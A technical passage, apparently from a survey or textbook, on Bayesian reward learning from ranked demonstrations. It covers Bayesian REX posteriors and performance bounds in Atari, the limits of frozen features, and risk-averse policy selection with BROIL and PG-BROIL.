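0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 and 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 9.2

so the observed ranking has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)) = 0.83. The sampler now proposes w = (0.8, 0.6). The returns become 9.2 and 9.0, which puts the demonstrations in the wrong order, and the probability of the observed ranking falls to 0.45. If both weight vectors have the same prior density, the sampler moves to the new one with probability 0.45/0.83 = 0.54 and otherwise stays where it is. With 12 demonstrations, it multiplies 66 such probabilities at each step.

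The numbers depend on the scale of the features. If the network's outputs were twice as large, the same two weight vectors would give probabilities of 0.96 and 0.40, and the sampler would accept the move less often. Fixing the length of w does not fix the scale of the reward, because nothing fixes the scale of φ. The width of the posterior therefore depends partly on the feature scale that training happens to produce, and the β of 1 that Brown and colleagues use for the Atari games does not correspond to a definite level of human reliability.

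The likelihood also treats the 66 comparisons as separate judgements. If they all come from one ranking of 12 games, they contain less evidence than 66 separate judgements would, since 30 well-chosen comparisons are enough to establish any such ranking. A mistake in the ranking can also affect many of the comparisons at once.

### What the stored sums save

Suppose the 12 demonstrations last 1,000 steps each. If every proposal could change the whole network, each would require running the network 12,000 times, or 1.2 billion times for 100,000 samples. With frozen features, the network runs 12,000 times in total, and each proposal then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. The five minutes cover only this sampling. Training the features beforehand and training a policy afterwards both require a graphics processor.

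The same trick makes it cheap to evaluate a policy. Brown and colleagues let the policy play 100 games and average its feature sums to get Φ_π. They stack the N sampled weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W, and the product

W Φ_π

is a list of the policy's expected return under each of the N rewards. With the two weight vectors above, for example, a policy with average feature sums (20, 5) has returns of 16 and 19. The bound is the 5th percentile of this list, a lower quantile of return. (They use the plain percentile, without Brown and Niekum's allowance for sampling error.)

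The bound is on return rather than loss, because computing the loss would require the planning that the method avoids. An analyst can use the bound to compare policies, but not to measure how far any of them is from optimal. The learned reward and the game score are also on different scales, so the Atari experiments can mostly test only whether the bounds rank policies correctly.

### Rankings against demonstrations on small grids

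Brown and colleagues could compare Bayesian REX with ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on small grids, where planning is fast. They generated 100 random 6-by-6 grids with four known features and used a β of 50 for both methods. The table shows the average loss of the policy optimal for the posterior mean.

| Method and data | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
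| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random walks | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, random walks | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations ranked above random walks | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Ten random walks with a correct ranking were as informative as ten optimal demonstrations. Two ranked walks were nearly useless because they give only one pairwise comparison, whereas ten give 45. Ordinary Bayesian IRL assumes that the demonstrator is competent, so random walks mislead it however many there are. A variant that learns from both good and bad examples did better. Its loss fell to 0.843 when the researchers labelled the best and worst 10% of 20 ranked walks as good and bad, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

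The last row applies when the demonstrations are good but unranked. The researchers generated random walks and ranked them all below the demonstrations. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) had introduced a similar approach that creates worse examples by adding noise. On the grids, the loss stopped improving at 0.034, probably because comparisons with random walks don't help determine which of two good routes is better. Ordinary Bayesian IRL remains the better choice when a few optimal demonstrations and a fast planner are available.

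More data does not guarantee that a ranking method finds the right reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) studied several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on its loss, and kept every reward function consistent with all the limits. They constructed datasets on which these limits identify the right rewards almost perfectly, but under the reward that best fits the ranking, the truly optimal policy still scores lower than another policy by a fixed amount. Their theorem covers methods that choose a single best-fitting reward, as T-REX does, and does not establish how common such datasets are.

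### Playing Atari from 12 ranked games

For each of five Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained one policy on the posterior mean reward and another on the MAP reward. They used the same 12 demonstrations as T-REX, ranked by true score. GAIL, the fourth method in the table, tries to match the demonstrator's behaviour, so they gave it 10 demonstrations about as good as the best of those 12.

| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward | T-REX | GAIL |
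|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

(Some tables in the paper's appendix swap the mean and MAP scores.)

Every policy from Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration, and in three games the better of its two policies also beat T-REX. The methods also differed in their training tasks and in how they scaled the reward before training a policy, so these results do not show that the posterior itself improved play.

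It is also unclear from the games whether the mean or the MAP reward is better. The mean was far better in Enduro and moderately better in Seaquest and Space Invaders, while the MAP reward was slightly better in Beam Rider and Breakout. In the 2019 version, the MAP reward was better in four of the same five games.

### Testing the bound with a policy that does nothing

For each game, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true score and saved four versions, A to D, from weakest to strongest. In Beam Rider, their lower 5% returns were 7.9, 11.9, 24.9 and 31.5, in the same order as their true scores. But the better versions also played longer games, so a reward function that only added a small amount for each step survived would have ranked them correctly too.

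The researchers therefore added a policy that never presses a button. It scores 0 in all five games, but in some of them it survives until the emulator stops after almost 100,000 steps.

| Game | Do nothing, mean return | Do nothing, lower 5% return | Version A, lower 5% return | Version D, lower 5% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
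| Enduro | 245.9 | −31.7 | 48.2 | 192.9 |
| Seaquest | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 10.8 | 25.3 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 3.8 | 20.6 | 63.8 |

Beam Rider is the method's clearest success. Under the posterior mean, doing nothing looks nearly twice as good as version D, whose mean return is 57.6, but the lower bound ranks it below version D. The ranked demonstrations had left it unclear whether an idle moment was slightly good or slightly bad, so the sampled rewards disagreed slightly about it, and over 100,000 steps that disagreement became enormous. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the bound ranked the do-nothing policy, versions A to D and the two policies trained on the learned rewards in the order of their true scores.

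In Seaquest, the bound failed badly. Doing nothing had a lower bound of 842.5, more than 30 times that of any version that played. The learned reward was close to a fixed amount for each step survived. Mean return divided by game length was 0.0246 for version D and 0.0247 for doing nothing. The sampled rewards were similar enough in this respect that the longest game had the highest return even under the pessimistic ones.

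Zero points remain zero on any scale, so any positive lower bound is false, taken literally, for a policy that scores nothing. The bound was positive in three of the five games. In Breakout and Space Invaders it was only slightly above zero, possibly because the prior requires the worst demonstration to have a non-negative return. That can't explain the positive bound in Seaquest.

Brown and colleagues corrected the Seaquest posterior with one more ranked example. They added 3,000 steps of doing nothing, ranked it last, and ran the sampler again. The lower bound for doing nothing fell to −578.2, while the bounds for versions B to D were between 1.5 and 2.1. This remedy is effective, but someone has to think of the bad policy first or notice it when an agent discovers it.

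### When a good policy looks risky and a worse one looks safe

In Breakout, the policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401 points, but its lower bound was −370.2, far below the bound for doing nothing. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so none showed what happens when the ball reaches the upper rows of bricks. Brown and colleagues explain that the rankings could not rule out that a player should hit only the lower rows. A cautious operator would have rejected an excellent policy, which would have been reasonable given the data. After the researchers added one game by this policy, ranked best, and one of doing nothing, ranked worst, the bound rose to 289.1 for the policy and became −13.5 for doing nothing.

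A test in Beam Rider produced a more worrying error. Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of three policies:

| Policy | Mean return | Lower 5% return | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135 |
| Trained on the MAP reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649 |
| Exploits a safe gap between enemy firing lanes | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2 |

The bound was correctly lowest for the exploit. However, it was twice as high for the policy that scored 649 as for the one that scored 2,135, and this time all the games were equally long. Both bounds could be true, because a higher lower bound doesn't imply a higher return, but anyone who used them to choose between these two policies would have picked the worse one.

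The second policy had an unfair advantage because it was trained to maximise a reward from the same posterior later used to evaluate it. Fresh samples would not have removed this advantage, because every sample uses the same frozen features, including any errors in them. The 2019 version had a similar problem in Beam Rider, where the policy trained on the mean reward had a lower bound of 61.2 and scored 879, while a partly trained agent had a lower bound of 9.6 and scored 2,619.

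One of the researchers also played several games in odd ways. In Beam Rider, the bound correctly ranked a good game first, then a bad one, then one that pretended to play while avoiding hits, and finally one that sought out enemy bullets. It also ranked four driving styles correctly in Enduro, with ramming other cars last. In Space Invaders, hiding behind a shelter and never firing got a bound of 39.0 and no points, while shooting only at every other column got 25.9 and 315 points. The hiding player had survived longer. When the researchers cut all the games to 600 steps, the three players who were really shooting at aliens ranked highest, but the margin over hiding was small (15.0 for shooting at every other column, against 13.8 for hiding).

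Comparing games of equal length is an easy precaution, but it discards information wherever survival really matters.

### Ensembles and dropout

Ensembles and dropout are simpler ways to measure a network's uncertainty, and neither needs MCMC. An ensemble consists of several networks with different random starting points, and uncertainty is measured by how much they disagree. Dropout repeatedly switches off random parts of a single network and measures uncertainty by the spread of the outputs. Brown and colleagues tested an ensemble of five T-REX networks, and also a single network in which they 50 times switched off half of the last layer at random.

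The policies trained on these rewards gave mixed results. Dropout was best in Beam Rider, with 7,243 points, and the ensemble scored 1,165 in Space Invaders, slightly more than Bayesian REX. Bayesian REX did better than both in Breakout and Enduro. Dropout and the ensemble both scored zero in Seaquest.

For the bounds, the table shows whether the lower 5% return ranked versions A to D correctly and whether it ranked doing nothing below all four.

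| Game | Bayesian REX: A–D in order | Doing nothing last | Ensemble: A–D in order | Doing nothing last | Dropout: A–D in order | Doing nothing last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Breakout | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Enduro | yes | yes | nearly | yes | yes | no |
| Seaquest | nearly | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Space Invaders | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

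The ensemble ranked the do-nothing policy below all four versions in every game, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX failed to do so. But its bounds were so pessimistic about long games that the strongest version looked riskier than the weakest in Beam Rider and Breakout. In Space Invaders, it also gave the two best policies, those from Bayesian REX, lower bounds than the do-nothing policy. Dropout ranked the four versions correctly in every game but failed to rank the do-nothing policy last in three of them. In Seaquest, it gave that policy a lower bound of 10,478, compared with 214 for version D.

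The ensemble and dropout percentiles cover individual games, so they mix luck during play with uncertainty about the reward, while the Bayesian REX bound averages over 100 games first. In Breakout, the do-nothing games were also much longer in the ensemble and dropout tests than in the Bayesian REX test. The ensemble's five networks are too few to estimate a 5% tail. The spread from dropout doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate, whereas a posterior's should when the data determine the answer.

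A more recent comparison supports last-layer MCMC, at least for predicting preferences. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested five methods on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 simulated answers each. Their method keeps a Gaussian distribution over 200 directions in the space of all the network's weights, so earlier layers can vary too. It predicted new preferences better than a five-network ensemble, dropout and a Gaussian approximation around the best fit, but not significantly better than last-layer MCMC. Their method took 12 minutes, while last-layer MCMC took 780 because they reran the chain after every answer. The test preferences came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data, so the results are weak evidence about policies that behave in new ways, which is where the Atari bounds went wrong.

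### Accurate rankings and fast mixing

Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the preferences are accurate, the MCMC walk explores the posterior quickly, and the features are good.

Their Atari rankings were perfect because they came from the game scores. For T-REX, Brown, Goo and colleagues also paid crowd workers to compare demonstrations from the same games, taking a majority vote of six answers per pair. The vote matched the true score for 88% of pairs in Breakout but only 59% in Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games, but its Enduro score fell from 587 to 0.03. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong comparisons. These experiments measured policies rather than bounds, and a policy can perform well despite errors that make a posterior far too confident. Different people may also want different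 things. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd, none of their five methods predicted those answers well.

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* shows the walk's paths for three randomly chosen weights out of 65 in Breakout, and they appear to move around quickly. This is a weaker check than running several chains and measuring the effective sample size in the tail. In the 2020 version, each proposal in most games moved the weight vector by about 0.04 on a sphere of radius 1. If the rankings had left the posterior spread over most of that sphere, the 195,000 steps after the initial ones would contain only as much information as about 80 independent samples, four of them in the lowest 5%. A narrower posterior takes less time to explore, so the true number may be much higher. Each step takes very little compute, so running several longer chains would be an easy way to find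 out.

### Features that the network never learned

Poor features are harder to detect, because the posterior contains no sign of them. Suppose a network learns from recordings of a robot lifting patients, and its 64 features don't distinguish a gentle grip from one that bruises. Two lifts that differ only in the grip then have the same feature sums Φ, so their difference in return is w·(Φ − Φ) = 0 for every weight vector w. The lifts are equally good under all 100,000 samples, so the posterior gives this conclusion a probability of 1, even though one lift bruises the patient.

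More rankings can't correct the error while the network is frozen. If the nurse ranks the gentle lift higher, every sample gives the two lifts equal probability of being preferred, so the posterior doesn't change. If the lifts also differ in speed, the posterior may shift toward rewarding the gentle lift's speed instead. The remedy for Seaquest worked only because the features already distinguished doing nothing from playing.

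Nobody can check 64 unlabelled numbers for a missing feature the way an engineer can notice that tailgating is missing from a list of six features. The researchers plotted the numbers during play to look for clues to their meaning. In Enduro, some rose when the player overtook a car. In Breakout, many changed steadily and so worked as a clock, which would make it easy to learn a reward for survival. In Space Invaders, the frames reconstructed from the features left out the player's ship. The researchers think the features probably still contained it, but a reconstruction can't confirm this.

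A last-layer posterior's uncertainty about an unfamiliar situation depends on the features the frozen network outputs there. If the features take large values in directions that the rankings didn't constrain, the sampled returns spread out, as they did for the good Breakout policy. If the features resemble those of familiar situations, the returns stay close together and the situation seems safe.

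Studies of other networks with a posterior over the last layer have repeatedly found the second problem. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the usual way of training these networks can drastically underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce. *BaCOUn* (2020) explains that training a classifier favors features that separate the known classes from each other, which generally can't draw a boundary around the data as a whole. In its experiment, a new last layer trained on the frozen features solely to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones failed to do so. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) describes the same limit in a newer last-layer method, which can express uncertainty only about boundaries that are linear in the learned features. The same issue arises with last-layer posteriors for language models.

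High accuracy on new comparisons does not rule out bad features either. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward networks for three simulated robot tasks on more than 52,000 comparisons each, with all the necessary information in the input. The networks ranked between 93% and 98% of new pairs correctly. On the three tasks, policies trained on the learned rewards succeeded 10%, 60% and 1% of the time, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true rewards. The failing policies also scored higher than the good ones under the learned rewards.

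In one task, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. Almost all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. This distance becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. If signed distance were the only position feature in a frozen network, no last-layer weights could turn it into actual distance. Every reward in the posterior would then favour moving the spoon past the mouth, favour moving it away from the face, or ignore its position.

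## Choosing a policy under reward uncertainty

The bounds described so far are used to evaluate a policy already chosen, but a posterior over reward functions can also guide the choice. The simplest rule is to maximise return under the mean reward. This gives the lowest expected loss but doesn't account for how severe the losses could be in bad cases. At the other extreme, an agent can maximise its return under the worst reward it considers possible. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) presents BROIL, a method for choosing policies between these two extremes.

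### Planning for the worst reward

*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) treats worst-case planning as a game against an adversary, as Syed and Schapire did. Here the adversary can pick any feature weights for the reward under which an expert's policy is within ε of optimal. There is no posterior, so all of these weights count equally. Huang and colleagues prove that this game can be solved exactly in polynomial time if ordinary planning can. Their practical algorithm instead alternates between finding a good policy for the adversary's past choices and finding the worst weights for the policies so far. After T rounds it picks one of its T policies at random, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

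Choosing actions at random can improve a policy's worst-case return. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an agent that plays one of two actions with probability x, and the other with probability 1 − x, has a worst-case return of min{x, 1 − x}/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 0 if the agent always plays the same action and 5 if it tosses a coin. Under the mean reward, a coin toss can never beat the better of the two actions.

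In one test, the expert crossed a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid with the same four types and a fifth. The worst-case policy never entered the fifth type and otherwise favoured the same types as the expert.

A policy's worst-case loss depends on how large the rewards can be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that this loss is infinite for every policy unless the analyst limits the size of the rewards, and that it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces. They prefer to average over rewards, but averaging isn't neutral either. If every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely, some policies are more likely to be optimal than others before anyone has seen any data.

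A planner can also be too pessimistic if it picks the worst case separately at every step. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists planning for the worst reward in each state and planning for the worst reward over a whole trajectory as alternatives. Suppose a route crosses two squares worth 5 and −5 under one reward function, and −5 and 5 under another. The route is worth 0 under both, but adding the worst value of each square gives −10.

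### The BROIL objective

BROIL chooses the policy that maximises

λ · E[V_R(π)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[V_R(π)]

where R follows the posterior and CVaR_α is the average return over its worst 1 − α, for example the worst 10% when α is 0.9. With λ = 1, BROIL maximises return under the mean reward. With λ = 0, only the tail counts.

Suppose the posterior contains two rewards and the agent has two policies.

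| Policy | Return under reward 1 (probability 0.9) | Return under reward 2 (probability 0.1) | Mean | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Policy A scores 7λ − 20(1 − λ) = 27λ − 20, and B scores 5 for every λ. BROIL therefore chooses A only if λ is above 25/27, about 0.93. B's average return is 2 points lower than A's, but its tail return is 25 points higher, so BROIL chooses A only when the average is weighted more than 12.5 times as heavily as the tail.

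The choice between A and B also depends on the tail level. Half of the worst 20% comes from reward 1, so A's CVaR at that level is −5 and the λ above which A is preferred falls to 0.83. Over the worst 60%, A's CVaR is 5, the same as B's, so A is preferred at every λ above 0.

Brown and colleagues use CVaR rather than the value at risk partly because finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard. CVaR also gives a bound. The average of the worst 5% of returns can't exceed the 5th percentile, so a policy's CVaR is a lower bound on that percentile. (The final figure again needs samples that played no part in choosing the policy.)

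### Solving it as a linear programme

In a finite environment with known transition probabilities, BROIL is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Searching over occupancies instead of policies makes the problem linear. The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and a policy's return under a reward R is the weighted sum R·u.

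CVaR also needs rewriting, because with finitely many samples the edge of the tail can fall in the middle of one. The following definition works for any distribution:

CVaR_α[X] = max_σ ( σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) )

For policy A and the worst 20%, the best σ is 10. The return is 30 below σ with probability 0.1, which gives 10 − (0.1 × 30)/0.2 = −5, as before.

With N sampled rewards R₁, …, R_N and a shortfall z_i for each, the programme is to maximise

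λ · (1/N) Σ_i R_i·u + (1 − λ) · ( σ − Σ_i z_i / ((1 − α)N) )

subject to

- z_i ≥ σ − R_i·u and z_i ≥ 0 for every sample i
- Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) for every state s
- u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

Here p₀ is the distribution of start states. The second constraint requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of each action. (The standard-form version in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the shortfalls, which would reward them.)

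On a laptop, a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes. That excludes drawing the posterior samples, which is usually the slower part.

### Return or regret

BROIL's regret version replaces each return with the policy's return minus the demonstrator's under the same reward:

R_i·u − w_i·μ̂_demo

where w_i holds the feature weights of sample i and μ̂_demo is the average feature total of the demonstrations. When λ is 1, this makes no difference, because the demonstrator's average return is the same whichever policy the agent picks. It can change the answer when the tail counts. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the expert's route returns 100 under one reward and 70 under another, and a second route returns 90 under both. The second route has the better worst-case return. Measured against the expert, however, it is 10 worse in its worst case, so the regret criterion chooses the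 expert's route.

Another reason to measure regret is that CVaR depends on the constant that potential shaping adds to every policy's return, and demonstrations can't determine that constant. If shaping takes 30 off both policies' returns under reward 1 in the earlier example, A returns −20 under both rewards, while B returns −25 under reward 1 and 5 under reward 2. B's worst 10% is −25, so BROIL chooses A at every λ, even though A is still 5 better than B under reward 1 and 25 worse under reward 2. Subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels the constant, provided the demonstrator and the agent start in the same states.

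A related problem in worst-case training is that the adversary can choose among rewards that differ only by shaping. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes those options. In simple grid tasks, this led to policies with substantially higher worst-case returns for the same amount of reward uncertainty.

An analyst could also subtract the best possible return under each sampled reward, which PolicyWalk has already computed. The programme would stay linear but would minimise the tail of policy loss, the quantity that Brown and Niekum bound.

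### What BROIL did in two small problems

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, on the problem of when a factory should replace machine parts. The model had four states for the machine's age, and they drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior they had written themselves. Replacing parts was expensive, while doing nothing had a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, which grew with age. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0 and a tail of the worst 1%, it sometimes replaced parts at the two middle ages and always did at the oldest. Policies for values of λ in between had a slightly lower average return than the λ = 1 policy but did much better in the tail.

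The second problem was a small grid of white and red squares, with one demonstration that stayed on white. From the top right, the agent could take a shortcut through red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with β = 10 and used the worst 5% as the tail. With λ = 0, the regret version avoided red completely. The version based on plain return took the shortcut through one red square to guard against the possibility that white squares were penalized too.

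The baselines were maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a single reward, and LPAL, which plans for the worst reward relative to the demonstrator. Both tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals, so their policies wandered. BROIL beat them on average return and in the tail, but Brown and colleagues measured both on the same posterior samples that BROIL had optimised over, where no policy could score higher on BROIL's objective than BROIL's own solution. The result therefore shows how much worse the baselines do if the posterior is right, but not whether BROIL does better under a person's true reward.

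### The policy-gradient version

The linear programme needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. PG-BROIL, from *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021), needs neither. It improves a neural network policy by trial and error:

1. Run the current policy and record some trajectories.
2. Compute the average return V_i of these trajectories under each sampled reward.
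3. Find the best σ by trying each V_i in the CVaR formula.
4. Make actions more likely if they did well under a weighted mixture of the rewards, in which reward i has weight p_i · (λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)) if V_i ≤ σ, and p_i · λ otherwise.
5. Repeat with the new policy.

Here p_i is the probability of reward i. In the two-policy example, with λ = 0.5 and the worst 10%, an agent following policy A would give reward 2 a weight of 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55, although the probability of reward 2 is 0.1. Evaluating the same trajectories under many rewards takes more computation but no more experience in the environment.

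The weights are inaccurate when there are only a few hypotheses. In one test, Javed and colleagues used seven equally likely rewards and a 5% tail. The worst reward has a probability of 1/7, and the formula counts all of it even though only 5% belongs in the tail. This makes the tail's part of the update 2.9 times too strong, so a λ of 0.5 has the effect of a λ of about 0.26.

### Experiments with PG-BROIL

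Three tests used hand-written priors. The first was a pole-balancing task with seven possible reward functions, in which the left side of the track was better on average but might be much worse. In the second, a simulated robot could cross grey ground that, under a prior over five hypotheses, had an average reward of 5 but a 5% chance of a reward of −500. The robot drove straight across it at high λ and almost entirely avoided it at low λ. In the third, a robot arm entered a risky region less often as λ fell.

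The other three tests used Bayesian REX to infer the posterior from a few ranked demonstrations, keeping 20 samples each time. In TrashBot, a robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border. It learned from three comparisons, and its reward had three features: being in the grey area, being in the white area and picking up rubbish. In Reacher, a robot arm had to stay at a target and avoid a region that no demonstration had entered. It learned from five comparisons, and its reward had two features. The table shows averages per episode.

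| Method | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning (copies actions) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL (risk-averse GAIL) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Bayesian REX, mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
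| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 after three comparisons, while the five other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7.

These differences are large, but the comparison gives PG-BROIL an advantage. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report results for the value of λ that worked best, which nobody could identify without knowing the true reward. The TrashBot result also varies within the paper. Another table gives PG-BROIL 9.2 pieces of rubbish and 2.0 steps in grey, while GAIL, with 82 times as much training, gets 3.3 and 0.35.

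In TrashBot, caution helped because the three comparisons left it unclear whether the robot should collect rubbish or stay in the white area. The mean reward gave both about the same value, so an agent could score well by staying put. Staying put was bad under some of the sampled rewards, and PG-BROIL had to do well under those too.

In Reacher, the mean reward gave the unexplored region a slightly positive weight. The demonstrations contained no evidence about the region, so its exact average weight under a symmetric prior would be zero. The positive value probably came from using only 20 samples. Even with a weight of exactly zero, the agent would have had no reason to avoid the region.

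### Choosing λ and the tail level

The best λ was 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing, and the Reacher result used 0.15, so there is no obvious default. It is more practical to compute policies for several values of λ, plot their average return against CVaR, and choose one from the curve. Someone who knows the minimum CVaR they will accept can avoid choosing λ by adding that minimum to the linear programme as a constraint and maximising average return.

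The tail level should depend partly on the number of samples. With 2,000 samples, the worst 1% contains 20 of them. With 20 samples, the worst 5% is a single reward function, and an important one may be missing from the sample. If the two-policy agent drew 20 independent samples, it would miss reward 2 in 12% of runs (0.9²⁰) and then choose A at every λ. The tail can also be too wide. Javed and colleagues found that λ hardly affected behaviour when the tail was the worst 20% or more.

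Caution can lower average return by a little or a lot. On the 100 grid worlds in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, optimising CVaR with accurate posterior samples lowered average return by 4.4 points and raised return in the worst 10% by 2.2. The trade-off was much worse with QVIRL's approximate posterior. Extreme caution can even lower returns in the worst cases. On the grey ground, PG-BROIL's policy for λ = 0, the most cautious setting, had a lower average return and a lower CVaR than its policy for λ = 0.2, because training became unstable when it depended on so few rewards. A smoother measure of risk gave similar results.

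### Hypotheses the posterior does not contain

If reward 2 is missing from the reward class, policy A appears certain to return 10. Its mean and CVaR are then both 10, so BROIL chooses it at every λ, including the most cautious setting, λ = 0. If reward 2 is the true reward, policy A actually returns −20.

The same problem can arise when an approximate posterior gives a reward too little probability. BROIL can multiply a reward's posterior probability by at most 1/(1 − α), which is 10 for a tail of the worst 10%. If an overconfident approximation gives reward 2 a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.1, A's CVaR rises from −20 to 4, and BROIL chooses A whenever λ is above 0.19. A narrower tail would lower A's CVaR again, but no tail level can do so if reward 2 has zero probability.

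In these examples, cautious planning succeeded with a reward class that could already represent the uncertain feature. Huang and colleagues' agent avoided the fifth terrain because the reward class already had a feature for it, and the Reacher posterior had a weight for the uncertain region, with values spread between −1 and 1. Brown and colleagues write that BROIL "does not guarantee safety", since it protects only against the agent's uncertainty about the reward it has learned to represent.

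One remedy is to keep more hypotheses about the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward an engineer writes down as evidence about what the engineer wants, valid only for the environments the engineer had in mind. In its example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava. Rewards that penalise lava and rewards that ignore it produce the same behaviour where there is no lava, so both remain plausible under the posterior, and a risk-averse planner avoids the lava. This worked even when the engineer had not built a lava detector, because lava produced different raw sensor readings from the other terrains. It could not have worked if the readings had been identical to those for dirt.

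Another remedy is to define the set of possible rewards by a general property instead of listing them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents a method that plans for the worst reward among those that correlate with the one the designer wrote, and reports better worst-case performance than an earlier method, ORPO. The designer doesn't have to anticipate each danger but must still decide how large the set should be, and a larger set makes the agent more cautious about everything.

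## Deciding when there are enough demonstrations and which to request next

When the reward posterior is uncertain, an agent can follow a cautious policy or ask the person for more demonstrations. Asking takes up the person's time but can remove the uncertainty. A bound on policy loss helps the agent decide when to stop asking and what to ask for next.

### Turning a bound into a stopping rule

In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Brown and Niekum (2017) formalized the problem as demonstration sufficiency, which means determining whether a set of demonstrations is enough to put the 95th percentile of a given policy's loss below a safety margin ε. Their procedure recomputes the value-at-risk bound after each new demonstration. It stops when the bound drops below ε, or reports failure after a set maximum number of demonstrations.

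In one example, a robot on a small grid received up to three demonstrations, each from a different starting square. After two, every value-at-risk bound on the loss was below 0.0074, because the third demonstration would have added no information about the reward. The worst-case feature bound stayed high until the third, because it compares feature totals and so requires demonstrations that start from every square.

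It is hard to say whether a loss of 0.0074 is acceptable without knowing what the best policy earns. Trinh and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use two criteria with more meaningful units. One is the normalised policy loss,

nEVD(π, R) = ( max_π′ V_R(π′) − V_R(π) ) / ( max_π′ V_R(π′) − V_R(π_rand) )

where π_rand picks actions uniformly at random. If the best policy is worth 100, the random one 20 and the robot's 92, the normalised loss is 8/80 = 0.1. An optimal policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The robot stops when the bound on the 95th percentile of this loss falls below a threshold. Multiplying the reward by a constant, or shaping it with a potential, changes neither side's ratio, so this criterion avoids two of the ambiguities that demonstrations can't settle.

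The other criterion is percent improvement over a baseline policy π_base, such as one already in use:

improvement(π, R) = ( V_R(π) − V_R(π_base) ) / V_R(π_base)

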